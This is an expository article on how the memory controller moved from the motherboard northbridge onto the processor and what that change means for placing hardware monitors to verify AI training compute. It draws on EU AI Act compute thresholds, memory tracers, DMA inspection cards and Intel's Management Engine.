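# The move of the memory controller onto the processor, and where to place monitors for AI compute governance

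## What the northbridge did, and what AI compute governance asks of hardware

A northbridge was a chip on the motherboard of a personal computer that connected the processor to main memory and to the graphics card. It contained the memory controller, the circuit that turns a processor's read and write requests into commands to the memory chips. A second chip, the southbridge, served slower devices such as disks, USB ports, and the storage that holds the machine's firmware, the low-level code a device needs to start and run. The names come from block diagrams that put the processor at the top, like north on a map. From 2003, AMD and then Intel moved the memory controller onto the processor, and the northbridge disappeared.

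AI compute governance is the attempt to make and enforce rules about AI through the chips that train and run it. Many of its proposals need a monitoring hook, a point in the hardware where a monitor can read, count or block the traffic passing through it. The northbridge could have been such a point for memory traffic. Its disappearance raises the questions of where a monitor could sit in the servers that train AI models today, and whether it would still have a place after further integration.

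### One memory read in 2002

A typical PC of 2002 had a Pentium 4 processor and Intel's 845 chipset. In its datasheet, Intel (2002) describes the job of the chipset's northbridge as managing the flow of information between four interfaces.

| Link from the northbridge | What was at the other end | Peak rate |
|---|---|---|
| Front-side bus | Processor | 3.2 GB/s |
| Memory interface | Main memory | 2.1 GB/s |
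| Graphics port (AGP) | Graphics card | 1.06 GB/s |
| Hub interface | Southbridge | 0.27 GB/s |

Suppose a program needs a number that is not in the caches, the small, fast memories on the processor's die (the piece of silicon that carries its circuits). The read then goes as follows.

1. The processor puts the address on the front-side bus, together with a code for the type of request, and a separate signal marks the start.
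2. The northbridge takes the request into a queue with room for twelve and compares the address with its map of the machine. The address may belong to main memory or to the graphics card. If it belongs to neither, the request goes down to the southbridge.
3. For a main-memory address, the controller splits the address into a bank, a row and a column. With one common type of 256 MB module it uses 2 bits for the bank, 13 for the row and 10 for the column, which gives 2²⁵ locations of 8 bytes each, or 256 MB.
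4. The controller selects the right set of memory chips and sends them the row and then the column over the same thirteen wires. Data start to arrive 2 or 2.5 clock cycles after the column command.
5. The memory chips return 64 bits at a time in bursts of four, so each burst carries 32 bytes. The processor fetches memory in cache lines of 64 bytes, and a line therefore takes two bursts. If error correction is on, the northbridge checks eight extra bits for every 64 and repairs single-bit errors.
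6. The northbridge puts the line on the front-side bus, which moves all 64 bytes in two clock cycles.

Other devices also reached memory through the northbridge. A disk controller or network card can read and write memory without the processor copying the data, which is called direct memory access (DMA). In the 845 machine, these requests went from the southbridge to the northbridge, which put the address on the front-side bus so that the processor could check its caches for a newer copy. Requests from the graphics card in AGP's own protocol skipped that step, so a probe on the front-side bus would have missed them. A probe on the southbridge link would have missed the processor's own memory accesses. Only the northbridge and the wires connecting it to memory carried all the memory traffic.

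The northbridge could also block certain devices from accessing parts of memory. Intel set aside a region of memory for system management code, which the operating system normally could not reach. When the graphics card or a device behind the southbridge tried to read that code through the region's high address range, the northbridge returned the contents of address 0, and it ignored attempts to write.

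Memory requests that the processor could satisfy from its caches never reached the front-side bus or the northbridge, so a program with a small working set could compute for hours and leave little trace outside the processor. The traffic that did cross the northbridge consisted of addresses and bytes, and a read request did not identify the program that issued it or the purpose of the calculation.

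### Why AI governance turns to chips

Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the standard case for regulating compute rather than data, algorithms or finished models. Large training runs need buildings full of equipment and a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can keep advanced chips from particular buyers. Operations can also be counted, unlike ideas. Concentrated manufacturing makes regulation easier too. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips below the 14-nanometre generation.

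EU law already relies on counting training computation. Under the AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The model is then classified as posing systemic risk, and its provider has extra duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting.

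The figure comes from the developer. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, and supplies the information that proves it. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative when nobody has notified it, but only if it finds out about the model.

Official instructions for the arithmetic came in July 2025 with the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). There the European Commission (2025) allows any method of estimation, so long as the result is accurate to within 30% in the provider's "best judgement", and describes two methods. One works from the model. For many large language models the computation is roughly

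C ≈ 6 · P · D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (pieces of text) in training. The other method works from the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the average fraction of that peak the chips reached. One of the Commission's worked examples is a small language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre AI chip. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. On the same assumptions, reaching the 10²⁵ threshold would take about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for a little over three weeks.

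The hardware formula makes it fairly clear that a monitor would be for verifying running time and utilisation. An inspector can count chips and look up their peak speed, but running time and utilisation are in the operator's logs. A developer that reported 25% utilisation when the truth was 50% would halve its reported total, and an outsider who knew only the number and model of its chips could not tell.

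Even a perfect count of operations would not give the legal figure for training compute, because the European Commission defines training compute partly by purpose. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Evaluations of the model need not count, and neither do failed experiments that only provide lessons for the staff. Developers may also leave out operations that recompute intermediate results to save memory. A hardware counter would record all of these as arithmetic, so someone has to classify the operations by purpose, and at present the developer does.

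Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand information, evaluate models and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give developers good reason to report honestly, and they may well be doing so. But Ansari points out that the EU, the UK and the United States under its 2023 executive order (revoked in January 2025) all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, and none set up an independent technical means of checking them.

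There are serious objections to the whole approach. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and governments. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires. And as Ansari describes, a developer can train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and distil from it a smaller model that stays under the threshold. The Commission's own guidelines leave this loophole partly open, since the teacher's training need not count towards the smaller model's total. Monitoring hardware cannot fix a poorly defined threshold. But these objections seem to apply more to the threshold than to measurement, because the Commission can amend the threshold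 by delegated act, and someone will still have to check compute use against whatever threshold it sets.

Distributed training is a more awkward problem. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Ansari also quotes a sceptic who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", and that nobody could govern it without controlling distributed computing in general. If training spreads out like this, monitors that detect large clusters would miss it. A counter attached to each chip would still work, provided somebody could add up the counts.

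### Four tasks

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in or around a chip that reports, proves or limits how people use the chip. Ansari sorts twenty such mechanisms and related controls into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and puts chip location under monitoring. Location deserves its own heading because it requires the hardware to do something quite different.

Reporting usage means getting from the machine a count or log of, for example, chip-hours, operations or bytes moved. A hook for this only has to read data. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip types and power draw to bill their customers, so part of the task is routine if the operator cooperates.

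In verification, a prover operates the chips and makes a claim about them, and a verifier checks the claim. The claim might be that a training run stayed under a threshold, or that it did not use a certain dataset. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed checking such claims with a trusted execution environment, a protected mode that shields code and data from the rest of the machine. The chip would then supply an attestation, a signed statement about its identity and the software it is running. This would let the verifier learn whether the claim holds while keeping the prover's code and data private.

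Enforcing limits means the hardware stops or slows work that breaks a rule. To do this, a monitor must either control the chip or form an interlock, a component on the data path that traffic cannot bypass, rather than only read traffic. CNAS favoured operating licences, which would make a chip's operation depend on a key that the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews. Other designs place a guarantee processor beside the AI chip. This processor checks use against agreed rules and can itself be audited.

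Establishing a chip's location matters mostly for export controls. One method is to time a signed exchange of messages between the chip and a server at a known place. Nothing travels faster than light, so a round trip of t seconds puts the chip within c · t / 2 of the server, where c is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The method requires a key that the owner cannot copy out of the chip, but it does not require observing the chip's memory traffic.

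### Four tests for a monitoring hook

Whatever the task, four questions decide how much a given hook is worth.

1. Coverage: must the relevant traffic pass it?
2. Meaning: can the monitor tell what the traffic is for?
3. Bypass: can the owner go round it or falsify its output?
4. Independent checking: can a party that does not trust the manufacturer check it?

How strictly a hook must prevent bypass depends on who owns the hardware. CNAS distinguished minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and warned that commercial security features do not usually hold against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Ansari argues against requiring perfect resistance. A hook should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies, and should ensure that tampering by states leaves evidence an inspector can find later.

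Independent checking is easy to overlook because a domestic regulator may trust the chip's designer, but a foreign government has less reason to. The keys that sign an H100's attestations go into the chip at manufacture, so anyone who relies on the signatures also relies on the company that put the keys there. Ansari considers a backdoor inserted during design, packaging or manufacturing a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips, because it would affect a whole production run.

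The northbridge of 2002 would have had a mixed score. Its coverage of memory traffic was excellent, except for what stayed in the caches. It did poorly on meaning because it handled addresses and bytes but did no arithmetic. It was also weak on bypass, since the machine's startup firmware programmed its address map and the owner could open the case. It does best on independent checking. Its memory wires ran across the motherboard and followed a public industry standard, so in principle an outsider with suitable probes could compare the chip's reports with the signals on the wires without Intel's help.

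### From the northbridge to the AI server

An AI server has more places where a monitor could go. Most of the arithmetic happens in accelerators, chips built for AI such as data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs. An accelerator typically works from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies beside the accelerator die in the same package. Network interface controllers (NICs) connect the server, or the accelerators directly, to the data-centre network. The server also has an ordinary processor, which may keep its memory controllers on a separate I/O die inside its package. On Intel machines, the remaining chipset functions moved to a platform controller hub, which does not carry traffic between processor and memory.

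Integration took one good observation point, the northbridge, off the motherboard. One could infer that it will probably take others from these machines, and that rules that depend on a monitor outside the chip will not last. No published work appears to make this whole argument. Ansari remarks that policy writers rarely engage with the engineering and that hardware-security engineers rarely write about governance, which may be why.

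The inference could be wrong for several reasons. Perhaps hardly anyone used the northbridge for monitoring, so losing it mattered little. The traffic that matters in AI training may be more like traffic on the old link to the graphics card, or on a network cable, than traffic on a PC's memory bus. And integration may create places to monitor as well as remove them, since a circuit on the die can count operations that no probe on a motherboard could detect.

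## How memory control moved onto the processor, 2003 to today

Several companies put a memory controller on a processor die before AMD did in 2003. Digital Equipment did it with the Alpha 21066 in the early 1990s, Cyrix with the MediaGX in 1997 and Transmeta with the Crusoe in 2000, all of them cheap or low-power chips. Intel also designed a budget processor with a built-in controller, called Timna, but tied it to an expensive type of memory (Rambus) and cancelled it in 2000. AMD's 2003 chips mattered more because they were its main line for PCs and servers, and because Intel, the market leader, did the same five years later.

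### AMD in 2003

AMD launched the Opteron, a server processor, on 22 April 2003, and the Athlon 64, a desktop processor, that September. Both belong to the K8 generation. The memory controllers in these chips took over a job traditionally done by the northbridge (Reichard 2003, *AMD*). The Opteron's controller drove two memory channels and the Athlon 64's drove one.

In a server with several Opterons, each processor had its own memory modules. To read another processor's memory, a processor sent a request over HyperTransport, AMD's new packet link, and the other processor's controller fetched the data. Memory traffic therefore no longer passed through a single point, even within one server.

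The link to the graphics card stayed on the motherboard, in a chip connected to the processor by HyperTransport. Nvidia's nForce3 combined this link with the southbridge functions in one chip. On boards that kept two chips, people still called the one with the graphics link a northbridge, although the processor no longer read memory through it.

AMD still used this arrangement in 2011, when its FX desktop processors came out. They needed an external northbridge, such as the 990FX, to provide the fast PCI Express (PCIe) lanes for graphics cards, but the memory controller was on the processor. An FX board therefore has the same path from processor to memory as an Athlon 64 board from 2003, even though it has a large northbridge under a heatsink.

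### Intel from 2008 to 2011

Intel kept its memory controller in the northbridge until Nehalem, the processor generation it began selling in November 2008 as the Core i7. Nehalem has controllers for three channels of DDR3 memory on the die. Intel also dropped the front-side bus. High-end desktops and servers instead used the QuickPath Interconnect (QPI), a packet link that connects processors to each other and to a chip on the motherboard. For the first Core i7, that chip was the X58, which the hardware review site AnandTech still called a northbridge although it had no memory controller. It had only the PCIe lanes for graphics cards and the link to the southbridge.

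The graphics lanes moved onto the processor in September 2009 with Lynnfield, a mainstream version of Nehalem. The processor now did all the fast work of the old northbridge, and Intel needed only one more chip on the motherboard, the platform controller hub. Intel connected this chip to the processor with the Direct Media Interface (DMI), the link that had joined the northbridge to the southbridge (Smith, 2011, *Intel Settles With NVIDIA*).

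Intel launched the 3400 chipset, one of the first generation of hubs (code name Ibex Peak), in the third quarter of 2009, according to its product page. That date fits the hardware, since the Core i7 of 2008 still used the X58 and an ordinary southbridge. Some accounts date the hub to 2008, probably because Nehalem came out that year.

In early 2010 Intel briefly moved the memory controller back off the processor die. Clarkdale, a cheap dual-core chip, had two dies in one package, with the cores on one and the memory controller, graphics and PCIe lanes on the other. Sandy Bridge put them all on a single die in January 2011. The part of that die with the memory controller, PCIe lanes and DMI link, which Intel calls the system agent, does essentially everything the northbridge used to do.

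### What went into the hub

Nvidia's GeForce 320M, which Apple used in its 2010 notebooks, combined a northbridge, a southbridge and a graphics processor in one chip. It contained a memory controller and sat between the processor and main memory, as the 845's northbridge had. People often describe the platform controller hub as a merged northbridge and southbridge too, but it has no memory controller.

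By contrast, Intel's datasheet for the 5 Series and 3400 Series hubs lists signals for DMI, PCIe, disks, USB, audio, firmware storage, clocks and displays, but none for memory modules (Intel, 2012). The hubs have up to eight PCIe ports for slower add-on devices, but the wide connection for a graphics card comes from the processor.

The hub is mostly a southbridge with a few additions. On machines with built-in graphics, the processor draws the picture and sends it to the hub, which has the monitor connections. The hub also generates clock signals, which previously came from a separate chip. The Management Engine, a small built-in computer that companies use to administer PCs remotely, moved to the hub from the northbridge. Intel has kept the hub on its desktop boards, and its April 2024 datasheet for the 700 Series still calls it the Platform Controller Hub (Intel, 2024). On many laptop processors,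 the hub is a second die in the processor's package.

### AMD from 2015 to 2019

In 2015, AMD also moved the southbridge functions onto the processor die with Carrizo, a laptop processor. AMD's desktop boards still carry a part called a chipset, but since 2017 it has been a PCIe device that adds USB ports, disk ports and more PCIe lanes. The processor can run without it, and AMD's server processors use no chipset.

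In 2019, with Zen 2, AMD split the processor up again. The cores sit on one or more small dies, and a separate I/O die in the same package holds the memory controllers and PCIe lanes. Small dies are cheaper to make because a defect ruins less silicon, and AMD could make the I/O die on an older manufacturing process. But every read that misses the caches must cross from one die to another, which adds delay. AMD doubled the largest cache on the core dies, which offsets part of that delay.

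AMD also reused the design of the desktop I/O die for the X570 chipset. Some Zen 2 boards therefore have two nearly identical dies, one in the processor package and one on the motherboard, and only the one in the package is connected to memory. Intel adopted a similar split for laptops in December 2023 with Meteor Lake, which puts the memory controller on a different die from the main cores.

### Two transfers in four machines

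In 2002, a memory read crossed the front-side bus twice, once in each direction. On an Athlon 64 or Sandy Bridge chip, the request goes from the caches to a memory controller on the same die, which replaces the one in the northbridge. In the Zen 2 layout, the request crosses the package to reach the controller on the I/O die.

DMA transfers changed differently. When a disk controller wrote a 4 KB block, or 64 cache lines, into memory in 2002, only the addresses reached the processor, for the cache check. From 2003 the data had to go there too, because the processor's controller was the only path to memory. The cache check could then happen on the die.

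| Layout | A core reads main memory | A disk controller writes to main memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2002: Pentium 4 with Intel 845 | Processor, front-side bus, northbridge, memory | Southbridge, hub interface, northbridge, memory |
| 2003: Athlon 64 or Opteron | Processor die, memory | Southbridge, HyperTransport, processor die, memory |
| 2011: Sandy Bridge desktop | Processor die, memory | Platform controller hub, DMI, processor die, memory |
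| 2019: Zen 2 desktop | Core die, link inside the package, I/O die, memory | Chipset, PCIe, I/O die, memory |

The path from disk to processor varies. On many 2003 boards, the data also crossed a graphics or expansion chip. On a Zen 2 desktop, a solid-state drive can plug into the processor's own PCIe lanes, so its data skip the chipset.

The 2019 layout is a little like the 2002 one. In both, a die without cores sits between the cores and memory, and data from a disk can reach memory without entering a core die. But in the 2019 layout, this die and its links to the cores are inside the processor package, where a probe on the motherboard cannot reach them.

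### What the move gained, and what it cost

The obvious gain was latency, the time from a request to the arrival of the data. An early test of the Opteron, AnandTech's *Look what we found, an on-die memory controller*, has figures for three machines:

| Processor | Where the memory controller was | Latency | Clock cycles spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opteron, 1.8 GHz | On the die | 85.14 ns | 153 |
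| Athlon XP, 1.8 GHz | Nvidia nForce2 northbridge | 139.8 ns | 250 |
| Pentium 4, 3.0 GHz | Intel 875P northbridge | 85.89 ns | 257 |

The Opteron cut memory latency by 39% compared with AMD's previous processor at the same clock speed. But the Pentium 4, whose controller was still on the motherboard, had practically the same latency as the Opteron. AnandTech pointed out that the Opteron's latency was far lower when measured in clock cycles. That seems a weak argument for the on-die controller, since a faster processor loses more cycles in the same number of nanoseconds wherever the controller is. The test may understate AMD's gain, though, because the Opteron required registered memory, a server type that adds a small delay. I/O design clearly mattered as well as the controller's location, and a good northbridge could still compete in 2003.

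By 2008 it was harder to isolate the effect of moving the memory controller. AnandTech's *A Quick Path to Memory*, a June preview of Nehalem, compared it with a Core 2 Extreme from Intel's previous generation. Latency fell by 30%, from 66.7 to 46.9 nanoseconds. Read bandwidth rose from 7.6 to 13.1 GB/s, and write and copy bandwidth improved by similar proportions. However, Nehalem had three memory channels to the Core 2's two, and the test board was an untuned pre-release model.

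The extra channel would have done little for the older machine, so the comparison is fairer than it looks. Two channels of the memory in that test can deliver 17.1 GB/s at peak, but the Core 2 Extreme's front-side bus moves 8 bytes 1,333 million times a second, which limited the transfer rate to 10.7 GB/s. More memory channels became useful to the processor only after Intel removed the bus. Ordinary programs gained much less than these numbers suggest. In the same preview, going from one channel to three changed the speed of WinRAR, a file-compression program that depends heavily on memory, by 10%.

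Servers with several processors had the worst problem with the bus. In *An Introduction to the Intel QuickPath Interconnect*, Intel (2009) described how it had tried to keep up:

- Until 2004, four processors shared one front-side bus and up to 4.2 GB/s.
- Around 2005, two buses raised the total to 12.8 GB/s.
- In 2007, each processor got a bus of its own, for a total of 34 GB/s.

With more than one bus, the northbridge had to pass cache checks between them, so Intel added a filter that tracked which caches held which lines and avoided most of these checks. Each bus also needed about 150 pins, so four buses took roughly 600 pins on the northbridge, not counting those for memory. A QPI port needs 84 pins and carries up to 25.6 GB/s, counting both directions. The fastest front-side bus carried 12.8 GB/s, so QPI carries about three and a half times as much per pin.

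AMD's design avoided the problem because every new processor came with its own controller. AMD's builder's guide for Opteron machines (2004) lists bandwidth of up to 5.3 GB/s per processor. Four Opterons would then have about 21 GB/s, five times as much as four Intel processors on a shared bus, provided that each mostly used its own memory. Intel reached 34 GB/s in 2007 without moving the controller, so bandwidth alone did not force the move. But Intel's northbridge was growing very complicated, and the company abandoned the approach a year later.

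The main drawback was less flexibility. If the controller is in the northbridge, a manufacturer can support a new type of memory with a new chipset and keep the processor. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon and AMD Opteron Battle Head to Head* counted this as an advantage for Intel, and treated Intel's large caches as a serious alternative to AMD's on-die controllers for reducing delays. When customers refused to pay for Rambus memory around 2000, Intel released a new northbridge for ordinary memory and kept selling its existing processors. It could not do the same for Timna, which had its memory controller on the processor.

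Both companies tried to limit the redesign that a new memory type would require. AMD designed K8 so that an external chipset could switch off the on-die controller and use its own, although this would have given up most of what was new about the processor. Intel separated Nehalem's cores from the rest of the die, which it called the "uncore" and which included the memory controller and the QPI links. In slides for the 2008 Hot Chips conference, Intel presented the uncore as the part that would vary from product to product. A new memory type still required a new processor, but Intel could keep the same cores.

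### How independent chipset makers lost the memory path

In the early 2000s, a company that had never made a PC processor could make the chip that controlled a PC's memory. Nvidia made the slow controller in the Opteron test. VIA and SiS, both Taiwanese, also sold northbridges. TechPowerUp recalled that buyers of Intel-compatible motherboards could once choose among chipsets from four or more suppliers.

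After AMD moved the memory controller onto its processors in 2003, Nvidia kept selling chipsets for them, with graphics links, disk ports and network ports but no memory controller. Integration alone therefore took Nvidia out of the memory path but not out of the chipset business, although Nvidia lost both on Intel machines.

An agreement of November 2004 gave Nvidia the right to make chipsets for Intel processors. According to Smith, Intel needed Nvidia's graphics patents and licensed its processor bus in return. Nehalem replaced that bus, and in February 2009 Intel asked a Delaware court to rule that the licence did not cover processors with integrated memory controllers. NVIDIA (2009) said in a press release that it was confident its licence applied, and the company then countersued. The agreement was confidential, so outsiders could not judge which company had read it correctly. That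 October, Nvidia stopped investing in its nForce chipsets because of the dispute, not for lack of demand. The blog post *NVIDIA will “postpone further chipset investments”* (2009) noted that every notebook Apple sold then had an Nvidia chipset.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, sued Intel in December 2009. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2010), Intel misled Nvidia about its product plans, so Nvidia spent time and money on chipsets that Intel never meant to allow. Intel (2009) called the case misguided and said it had competed fairly. The two sides settled, so no court ruled on the allegation.

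The settlement required Intel to keep an open PCIe interface on all its processor platforms for six years. It also barred design changes that hurt competitors' products without making Intel's own perform better. These terms protected makers of graphics cards, including Nvidia, whose cards people had begun to use for general computation, but they did not give other companies a place between the processor and its main memory.

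Intel and Nvidia settled their own dispute in January 2011. Intel agreed to pay $1.5 billion over six years, and Nvidia's chipset licence now explicitly excluded Intel processors with on-die memory controllers. Nvidia said it had finished with chipsets anyway. Smith doubted that the licence would have been worth much, because with memory control inside the processor a chipset maker could add little more than a southbridge. That seems right, since even if a court victory had kept Nvidia on Intel's motherboards, it could not have put Nvidia's controller back between the processor and memory.

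In August 2008, before Nehalem was on sale, VIA announced that it was leaving the market for chipsets for other companies' processors. Its marketing chief said the company had long expected that market to disappear (The Register, *VIA heralds end of third-party PC chipset biz*, 2008). VIA had not released a new chipset for AMD processors since 2004 or for Intel processors since 2006 (Mann, *VIA shuns Intel and AMD, exits third-party chipset market*, 2008). Softpedia attributed the exit partly to the move of memory controllers into processors and partly to Intel's tightening control over chipsets for its own processors. Integration probably hastened VIA's exit, but the timing makes it hard to attribute more than the last stage of it to Nehalem.

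Independent chipset design survived in a smaller role. Chewei Lin, who had run VIA's platform group, left for ASMedia in 2007, and Softpedia reported that about 40 engineers went too. ASMedia later helped AMD design most of its desktop chipsets for Zen processors. Those chipsets handle USB, disks and extra PCIe lanes. The processor's own memory reads never pass through the chipsets, and devices connected to them can reach memory by DMA only through a controller that AMD designed.

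## How hardware monitors of memory fared before and after the move

Computer architects and security researchers built hardware to observe PC and server memory before and after the memory controller moved. The architects wanted to know which addresses programs use so they could design better caches. The security researchers were mostly looking for rootkits, software that hides an intruder inside an operating system. They tried many of the positions outside the processor cores where a governance monitor might go, though none of them was measuring AI training and most could assume that the machine's owner would cooperate.

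### Tracing the front-side bus

When several processors shared a bus, one probe could record all their memory requests. *HMTT* (2011), a paper on memory tracing, names three instruments that did this, PHA$E and ACE on Intel's front-side bus and IBM's *MemoriES* on an IBM server bus. *MemoriES* was a board of memory chips and FPGAs (chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure). While the server ran real programs at full speed, the board followed the bus traffic and calculated how caches of other sizes and designs would have handled it. Many software simulators could not simulate commercial programs of realistic size.

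Tracers could not use this method after Intel dropped the front-side bus with Nehalem. *CPU Transparent Protection of OS Kernel and Hypervisor Integrity with Programmable DRAM* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2013) describes the link between cores and controller as "hidden and inaccessible by a snoop device". The QPI links between processors still run across the motherboard, but the data a processor reads from its own memory modules does not cross them. The loss probably affected few people, since the tracers were specialised research instruments.

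The wires from the controller to the memory modules were still exposed, and one group was already using them to trace memory traffic. *HMTT*, by Bao, Chen and colleagues, presented a tracing system meant to work on any platform. An FPGA board sits in a spare memory slot, where it receives the same commands as the ordinary modules (the Institute of Computing Technology's *HMTT Design*). The board works out the address from the commands and records it with the time and whether the access was a read or a write. A later version, described in the Institute of Computing Technology's *HMTT v3*, works on Intel, AMD and Chinese Loongson machines with up to 512 GB of memory. So outsiders could still trace memory traffic after the move, but only between the controller and the memory modules.

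The board is limited by memory speed and data volume. It works fully with DDR3-800 memory, which moves up to 6.4 GB/s per channel, but only partly with DDR3-1600, which is twice as fast. Its cable carries 1 GB/s to 5 TB of disks, which would fill in under an hour and a half. For a training run of several weeks, the board would have to send summaries instead. It can already compute some, such as total bandwidth and the most heavily used pages of memory.

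HMTT also records only the memory requests that miss the caches. According to the Institute of Computing Technology's *HMTT* overview, switching the caches off gives a complete trace but makes the machine run 10 to 100 times slower. To separate a device's accesses from the processor's, the researchers had software on the machine insert markers into the trace. This works for performance research, but a dishonest owner could insert the wrong markers.

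### Counters inside the processor

Architects often don't need a record of every memory address accessed. Processors have on-die counters for particular events, and Doyle, Matthews and colleagues, in *Performance Impacts and Limitations of Hardware Memory Access Trace Collection*, describe these as the usual tool for diagnosing performance problems. They add that some problems require a full trace, which has very high overhead when collected in software.

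To estimate memory traffic, one counts the cache lines that the processor fetches from memory (refills, R) and the changed lines that it sends back (write-backs, W) over a time t. With lines of 64 bytes, the bandwidth is

B = 64 · (R + W) / t

For example, 100 million refills and 25 million write-backs in one second amount to 8 GB/s of memory traffic. The counters measure total traffic, but don't record the addresses or the data.

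Counters can also be part of a control system. Izhbirdeev, Hoornaert and colleagues, in *Coherence-Aided Memory Bandwidth Regulation*, describe two earlier systems that limit how much memory bandwidth each core uses:

- MemGuard has the counter interrupt the core when its allowance runs out. Interrupts take time, and making the control ten times finer can mean twenty times as many of them, so MemGuard works in steps of milliseconds.
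- MemPol has another processor on the same chip read the counters and halt the core through its debugging connections. It works in microseconds, but a core can exceed its limit between two readings.

Izhbirdeev and colleagues' own design, MemCoRe, can identify which region of memory an access went to, which neither of these systems can do. They built it on a Xilinx chip that combines four Arm cores with an FPGA that can help keep the caches consistent. When a core fetches a line that is not in its caches, the chip sends the FPGA a request to check for a copy, and the request contains the address. The FPGA can therefore count fetches by region and halt a core within nanoseconds. However, MemCoRe misses write-backs, and it can identify which core made a fetch only if each core uses only its own addresses.

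MemCoRe does inside the chip roughly what a front-side bus probe used to do, but it can do so only because the manufacturer gave the FPGA access to this traffic. Counters have replaced bus tracing for measuring totals, which may be all that a usage report needs. They are less useful to an outsider who distrusts the owner, because software on the machine normally sets them up and reads them. A regulator would need a way to get the numbers out without the owner changing them, and the same is true of the counters in accelerators.

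### Plug-in cards

A card in an expansion slot can read main memory by DMA without help from the operating system. *Copilot* (Petroni, Fraser and colleagues, 2004) used such a card to look for rootkits. The card had its own processor and memory and a separate cable to an administrator's laptop, so it could raise an alarm even if an intruder controlled the whole operating system.

1. The card started from a list of where the important parts of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) were. The kernel uses virtual addresses, which the card had to convert into physical ones. For the main part of the kernel it subtracted a constant, and for the rest it read the kernel's own conversion tables.
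2. It fetched the kernel's code and the table of functions that programs call.
3. It computed a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, for each piece.
4. It compared the hashes with ones it had made when the kernel was presumably clean, and reported any difference to the laptop. A person then decided whether an administrator or an intruder had made the change.

The card detected all 12 rootkits in the test within 30 seconds of installation. The researchers also measured how much it slowed a busy web server:

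| Interval between checks | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.84% |
| 15 seconds | 1.59% |
| 5 seconds | 3.80% |
| None (continuous checking) | 13.5% |

Occasional checks by the card slowed the computer only slightly, but a rootkit could in principle change the kernel and restore it between two checks. Petroni and colleagues suggested checking at random intervals to make this harder. The card could not read the processor's registers or caches, and because it could not pause the processor, it sometimes read data halfway through a change.

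Copilot's method depends on kernel code staying the same. A model's weights change at every step of training, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. A similar card in an AI server could check that the approved software was still in memory, but it would need another method to determine what that software was training.

Plug-in cards that read memory still worked after the memory controller moved. In *LO-PHI*, Spensky, Hu and Leach used one to study malicious software on a machine with a Xeon X5670, which has its controller on the die. Memory throughput changed by at most 0.4%, and they could not be certain that the card caused even that change. But the card read only 14 MB per second, so copying the machine's 2 GB of memory took almost two and a half minutes. Because memory changes during that time, the copy mixes data from different moments.

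The more serious problem is that the card may not read the right data. In 2007 the security researcher Joanna Rutkowska demonstrated on AMD64 machines that a plug-in card can be made to read different data from what the processor reads at the same memory address, as recounted in *A 3D-Stacked Architecture for Secure Memory Acquisition* (Cox, Yan and colleagues, 2016). A card relies on other components to route its requests, so whoever controls the routing can control what the card reads.

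Integration did not cause this problem. Liu and colleagues point out that, whether the memory controller is in a northbridge or in the processor, a card's requests pass through several components that an intruder may be able to reconfigure. The routing has since become more flexible, because newer machines have an IOMMU, a circuit that determines which parts of memory each device can reach. The IOMMU protects the machine against malicious devices, but it can also block a monitor. Spensky and colleagues acknowledge that their method would fail if the IOMMU blocked device access, but they could switch it off because they controlled the machines they were studying. In AI governance, the prover would control this setting, and the verifier would have to find out whether it was correct.

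One response is to combine the card with something the owner needs. In *SystemWall*, Biedermann and Szefer connected a DMA reader to a box on the machine's network cable. When the machine opens a connection, the box holds back the reply, searches memory for the program responsible, and completes the connection only if it recognises the program as permitted. They admit that software on the machine could block or redirect the reads, or present false data. If the reads fail, the box can keep the connection closed, so an owner who blocks them loses the network too. The arrangement does much less against convincing false data.

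Cox and colleagues proposed putting the memory reader inside the processor package. Circuits next to a layer of stacked memory would copy each page of main memory and sign it with a key in the processor. The signature would also cover the page's number and a random value chosen by the inspector, so the inspector could detect missing pages and old copies. Software on the machine would start the process and send out the results, but it could not alter a page without invalidating the signature. This seems a good solution to the routing problem, but it needs a new processor and memory controller, and the inspector has to trust the company that makes them.

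### Intel's Management Engine

Intel's chipsets already contained a microcontroller, a small computer that could read main memory. In a project called DeepWatch, Yuriy Bulygin and David Samyde extended it to search memory for rootkits that hide beneath the operating system. Liu and colleagues note that DeepWatch took snapshots, as Copilot did, and so could miss brief changes.

Zhou, Xiao and colleagues did something similar in *Nighthawk* (2019) with the Management Engine, the built-in computer for remote administration. They chose it because it has its own processor, memory and operating system, and because Intel had included it in virtually every chipset since 2008, so nobody would have to buy a card. A later and fuller version, *A Coprocessor-Based Introspection Framework Via Intel Management Engine* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues), also used it to list running programs and memory use.

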